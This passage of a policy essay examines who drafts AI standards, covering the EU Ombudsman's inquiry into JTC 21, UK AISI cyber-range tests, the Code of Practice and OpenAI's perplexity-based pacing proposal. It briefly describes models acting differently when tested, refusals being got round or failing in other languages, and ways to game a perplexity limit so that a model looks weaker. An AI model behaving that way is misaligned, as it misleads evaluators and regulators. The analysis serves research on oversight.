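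The European Commission says that it does not hold the minutes and that CEN and CENELEC hold the papers on their closed platform. But it had said earlier that the minutes are uploaded there after each meeting, and some of its officials can log in and read them, including five from the unit that supervises the AI Act. The Commission suggested that anyone interested could join a national standards body and take part.

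In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the Commission must make sure their drafting is open and balanced. It wanted the Commission to publish the names of experts' employers and the committee's minutes, make consultants name their clients, and adopt rules on balance like those for its own expert groups.

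The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September and sent the Commission 13 questions. The Commission defended the confidentiality of drafts and described how it supervises the standards work. CEN and CENELEC must report to it every six months on the AI work, including how they have helped small firms and civil society to take part. The Commission's own staff will assess the finished standards. It had previously used the consultancy Ernst & Young to assess standards for other laws, but that firm has people on JTC 21 and works for several technology companies.

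In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho accepted that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the work, but she thought that transparency was still a problem. The Court of Justice had ordered access to finished standards but had not decided whether the public interest also extends to minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to require more openness.

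The decision came on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. Anjinho nevertheless stressed that transparency matters in drafting any measure that will play a key role in applying EU law. The decision encourages the Commission to use the means it has to make standards bodies more open, and suggests ways to do so.

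The rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 supports the finding about substantive review. But the inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct, and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside the Ombudsman's jurisdiction. The decision therefore does not settle whether industry dominates JTC 21 or which count of its members is right.

The Commission could answer that question without waiting for the new standardisation regulation. It could ask CEN and CENELEC to state in their six-monthly reports how many experts work for companies, consultancies, public bodies and civil society, and to count consultants according to who pays them. The Commission could then publish the figures.

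## Whether the evidence carries over to AI safety tests

The European committee writes standards mainly for particular uses of AI, such as hiring and marking exams. Most of the work on testing the strongest general-purpose models, for example on whether they could break into a company's network, goes on elsewhere, in companies, government institutes and a few non-profit organisations. Few of these tests have become international standards, so anyone who expects industry to dominate them is arguing by analogy from food, cigarettes and software. The analogy depends on four premises:

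1. The companies whose models are tested hold the knowledge, models and computing power that testing needs.
2. The tests will gain legal or commercial force.
3. Taking part is costly, and few countries can do it.
4. The drafting procedure lets people who attend steadily shape the text.

If all four premises hold, AI companies will have much the same opportunity for influence that food and tobacco companies had. Showing capture would also require evidence that AI companies would use this opportunity against the public.

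### Public evaluators and company access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, provides the best evidence that governments can test AI themselves. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that the institute built in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI had OpenAI's models attack the network without human help. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

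AISI had not planted a way into the network, so the models found their own. But the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so the result doesn't show that they could break into a well-defended company.

No company wrote this test, which counts against the idea that only AI companies know how to examine their products. Computing power was not much of an obstacle either, since the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, a tiny fraction of the cost of training such a model. The main expense is hiring people who can build a realistic network and interpret what a model does in it.

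AISI still needed OpenAI's cooperation. The Dutch researchers could buy the cigarettes they tested in a shop, but AISI tested versions of the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers cannot get. An evaluator with only the public version might mistake a model's refusal for inability, until users with more time found a way round the refusal. AISI expects to test other companies' models in future, but British law does not require those companies to supply versions without safeguards. However, evaluators can run and modify models without permission if anyone can download the weights.

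AISI's findings also agreed with those of OpenAI, which had already given both models its "Critical" rating for cyber risk. A finding that OpenAI disputed, or that held up a profitable release, would test AISI's independence more. Much would then depend on whether the access agreement let OpenAI delay the report or remove parts of it.

Outside evaluators sometimes see more than they can publish. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, on a report about Anthropic by METR, a non-profit evaluator. Calvin suspected that the unredacted version contained figures on Anthropic's training progress that the public had not seen. Even if he was wrong, the redactions meant that readers could not check everything METR relied on.

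The first premise is therefore much stronger on access to models than on knowledge or computing power. A law could weaken it further by requiring companies to give public evaluators suitable versions of their models.

### How a test could gain force

EU law already gives standards a role in AI safety testing. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Until a harmonised standard exists, a provider can rely on an approved code of practice to show that it complies. Once the EU cites such a standard, a provider that follows it would be presumed to comply. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026.

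The United States has chosen a voluntary approach. In September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formalising industry self-regulation, though the accord leaves room for future laws.

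The accord could still create commercial pressure to pass tests. It asks each AI developer to appoint an external auditor to check its safety controls (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*), and auditors need a method to follow. One company, AIUC, already has a framework for AI safety audits, developed with input from AI companies and more than 250 executives of large American firms. If big customers write such an audit into their contracts, suppliers will have to pass it, as many already do with ISO management standards. Auditors whom the developers choose and pay would also have a commercial interest in the method, like the certifiers on ISO's environmental committee.

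The main objection to this premise is that AI tests go out of date quickly. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. By December two models had beaten the hardest network AISI had built. ISO's information technology standards take an average of 2.3 years from proposal to publication. If a committee copied today's hardest test into a draft, ordinary models would probably solve it before the standard was published.

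Models may also behave differently when tested. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that oversight depends on benchmarks that fail to capture how models "perform for the test", and that governing "through inquiry" would work better. Evaluators therefore have reason to keep changing their questions and to keep some unpublished. This makes AI tests a poor fit for ISO, which publishes its methods so that any laboratory can repeat them.

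The AI Act requires state-of-the-art tests instead of naming a specific test that could become obsolete. But someone must decide which tests qualify, and whoever does has much of the power that a standards committee has when it sets a fixed test. If the company decides, it is legally required to test but can choose the test itself.

### Which countries can take part

Few governments seem ready to evaluate advanced AI. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verifying that companies complied, and accountability. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had relatively stable arrangements on indicators such as reporting incidents or controlling how AI is deployed.

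The report used public information, so a country that tests models in secret could look unprepared. Its sample of countries does not represent the world, and Qiao and colleagues warn against treating the results as a ranking. Even so, a random sample would probably have included more poor countries and shown less preparedness.

The report's contributors are an example of participation outside ISO. They included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and other Chinese companies, as well as universities, the British Standards Institution, the intergovernmental body Smart Africa and Sri Lanka's computer emergency team. The listed writing group came from universities, a Beijing research institute and the conference's organisation. The companies could comment, but it is unclear from the list whether they changed anything in the report.

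The low price of AISI's runs suggests that poorer countries could do some testing, perhaps by sharing an institute. They also have knowledge that companies lack, such as knowledge of local languages and common frauds. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Swahili, and a Kenyan evaluator is better placed to notice. A country that makes no AI therefore has more reason to help test AI than to join a committee on medical scanners, because it can often rely on others' tests when buying scanners.

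So far this has not brought many poor countries onto the committees. Low-income countries' share in ISO's information technology work is only 1.4%. The third premise holds for now, and a shortage of specialists is likely to matter more than the price of computing.

### Rivalry between companies and between states

Steady attendance matters less if the people who attend disagree. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, so each has a strong incentive to expose a test that overrates a rival's model. But the cigarette companies eventually agreed to leave alone a flaw that helped them both, and AI companies also have interests in common. All of them would like cheap tests, protection for trade secrets and freedom to decide when to release a model, so rivalry is a weak safeguard on those subjects.

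Governments compete too. Basu writes that Trump treats American dominance of AI as central to his legacy, and China has its own companies to promote. In 2025 a Huawei executive chaired ISO's AI committee and an American institute ran its secretariat, so neither country could easily impose a text that the other opposed. They could still agree on vague wording that suited both countries' companies. If they failed to agree, two sets of tests might develop, and a company selling in a third country could choose the easier one.

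Much of the drafting also takes place under rules quite unlike ISO's.

| Route | Who drafts | Who decides | Who is absent or weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | Experts in working groups, many from companies | National bodies, by vote | Low-income countries, consumer groups, unions |
| International network of AI safety institutes | Staff of government institutes | The member institutes | China, low-income countries, civil society |
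| US government drafts | Staff of NIST, the federal standards agency | NIST, or a standards body that adopts the draft | Other governments |
| White House accord and industry consortia | Company staff | The companies | Consumers, workers, other governments |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent chairs | The chairs, then the Commission and member states | Governments outside the EU |

The international network began in November 2024 with ten members, all of them rich countries or the EU except Kenya. Its members test models together and compare methods, so public employees write the first version of a method. Companies are not members, though the institutes need their cooperation to test unreleased models. The network cannot give a method legal force, but a member could propose one to ISO or use it domestically.

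NIST has tried a different way to keep companies from controlling the drafting. In 2025 it began using public comments to write "zero drafts", early texts that it planned to offer to standards bodies as a starting point. A standards committee could then amend NIST's text instead of a company's. Foreign governments and companies may comment, but NIST chooses what goes into the draft, and it answers to a US administration that wants American industry to lead.

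In industry consortia, companies both write standards and decide on them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded one such consortium, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Deutscher reports that the signatories of the White House accord will also meet regularly to set "standards and best practices". All six signatories are American companies, and five develop frontier models. A method they agree on could reach ISO as a nearly finished text, as Microsoft's document format did.

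### The Code of Practice and its independent chairs

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI departs furthest from drafting by consensus, because the chairs who drafted it could reject a company's objection without the company's agreement. The Commission appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs from outside the AI companies, most of them academics. About 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments signed up to comment. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and a final text in July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline.

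The companies still had advantages. They could attend separate workshops with the chairs, and Corporate Europe Observatory complained that this gave them privileged access. Each round of drafting also gave participants many pages to review in little time, which favoured organisations with full-time staff. Large companies had bargaining power as well, because signing the Code is voluntary and chairs who want the main companies to sign must consider what would make them refuse. Meta did refuse, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

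Publishing the drafts makes influence easier to investigate than at ISO. Between the second and third drafts, for example, the chairs moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that companies had to assess to a list of further risks they might consider. Civil society groups objected. A researcher could compare that change with the companies' comments, though the chairs may have made it for their own reasons.

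The Code does address access. It calls for companies to let evaluators use suitable versions of a model, including ones with few safeguards, and to bring in independent evaluators for the riskiest models. A company may skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches and cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception will matter more if qualified evaluators are scarce.

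The Code mostly sets out a process for deciding how much risk is acceptable. Companies define their own levels of risk, explain them and say what they will do when a model reaches one. Having independent chairs therefore did not lead to fixed safety limits. The chairs may have avoided such limits because no reliable number was available, rather than because the companies objected.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

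Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, wanted AI companies to agree on limits and to require safeguards before each step up. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies could base such limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

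A language model learns first by pretraining, in which it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well. Perplexity measures only the result of pretraining. The tester takes a text of N tokens that the model has not seen and records the probability, p, that it gave to each token that came next:

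log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

With natural logarithms, perplexity is *e* raised to that number. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so under a limit, companies could not go below a certain perplexity until they had the required safeguards.

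OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models, measured on text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell by 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI says the sample of text was small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes partly from how OpenAI measured it.

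An advantage of perplexity over AISI's simulated networks is that models do not "solve" it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But it also misses a great deal about models' capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining result but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz points out that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

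Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own curve, but argued that a limit based on perplexity would overlook much of what makes models capable, be easy to game and push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Kaplan also said in the reply that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

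Unlike someone cheating in an exam, a company gaming a limit wants its model to look weak. One way is to use longer tokens, which raise perplexity without making the model worse at predicting text. Suppose two models each predict a passage with a total log-loss of 250. One splits the passage into 250 tokens, so its log-perplexity is 1.00 and its perplexity is 2.7. The other splits it into 200 longer tokens, so its log-perplexity is 1.25 and its perplexity is 3.5. If the limit prohibited perplexity below 3, only the second model would pass. A company could also leave text resembling the test out of its training data, so that the model does badly on the test without being much weaker elsewhere.

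A standard could close some of these gaps by requiring that loss be measured per character and that a public evaluator keep the test passages secret. But the evaluator would need the version of the model from before reinforcement learning, which leading companies rarely release. Testing perplexity would therefore make evaluators depend more on companies for access than AISI's cyber tests do. Evaluators would also need separate tests for what reinforcement learning adds.

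In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would limit the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects, and they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. Counting everything a company does would be the simplest rule, but it would restrict safety research. To apply any narrower definition, someone would again need access to the company's records.

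OpenAI's proposal doesn't fit Stigler's picture of firms that want regulation to keep competitors out, because a limit on the strongest models would bind the leading companies first and let others catch up. Pachocki also seems to want a slower pace. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports Pachocki's hope that voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared safety standards exist. But a company can sincerely want a limit and still prefer a measure that leaves its main source of progress unrestricted.

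Kaplan pointed out the gap even though Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning and would benefit from it. This is better evidence than the cigarette dispute that rivalry between companies can act as a safeguard. But objecting carried little risk, since nobody had yet asked either company to accept a binding limit.

The discussion has taken place mainly among company scientists, METR and independent writers. According to Mowshowitz, Altman has suggested that it could help the companies meet their promise under the White House accord to establish standards. OpenAI's measure could therefore become the first draft of a shared method without any committee choosing it. OpenAI has an opportunity to set the terms, but no text has yet been adopted that could show its influence.

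### Predictions that could fail

If the experience of food standards and ISO carries over, it should be possible to predict what standards for testing frontier AI will look like. The predictions below cover standards that ISO, IEC, CEN or CENELEC starts after 2026 and publishes by the end of 2031. The 7% figure is half the low-income countries' share of ISO's membership.

| Prediction | Observation that would refute it |
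|---|---|
| Most standards will tell companies how to test and document, and let them set the acceptable result | At least half contain a pass mark that the company cannot change |
| Most test methods in the first drafts will come from companies or their consortia | At least half come from public evaluators, universities or non-profit organisations |
| Low-income countries will make up less than 7% of the countries on the committees | Their share reaches 7% and stays there for three years |
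| Most standards will appear after the date in the first approved timetable | At least half appear on time |

Checking where test methods came from would require the committees to publish their first drafts and say who wrote them. Checking the other predictions would require only the finished standards, the membership lists and the project timetables. A standard that has not appeared by its planned date counts as late, even if the committee never publishes it.

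Late standards, and standards that set out processes rather than pass marks, would be weak evidence of industry influence, because rapid progress in AI could produce both. A committee may sensibly avoid a pass mark that will be meaningless in a year. Subjects that change more slowly, such as how often a model reveals private data, would help separate the two explanations. If committees avoid pass marks there too, and their comment tables show companies asking for a proposed one to be removed, rapid progress would be a poor explanation.

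The origin of the test methods is more informative. AISI, NIST and the network of institutes can all supply a first draft, so a committee that starts from a company's text will have had a public alternative. A research body dominated by tobacco companies developed the cigarette test for ISO. If committees adopt the public drafts, AI standards will have broken with that pattern.
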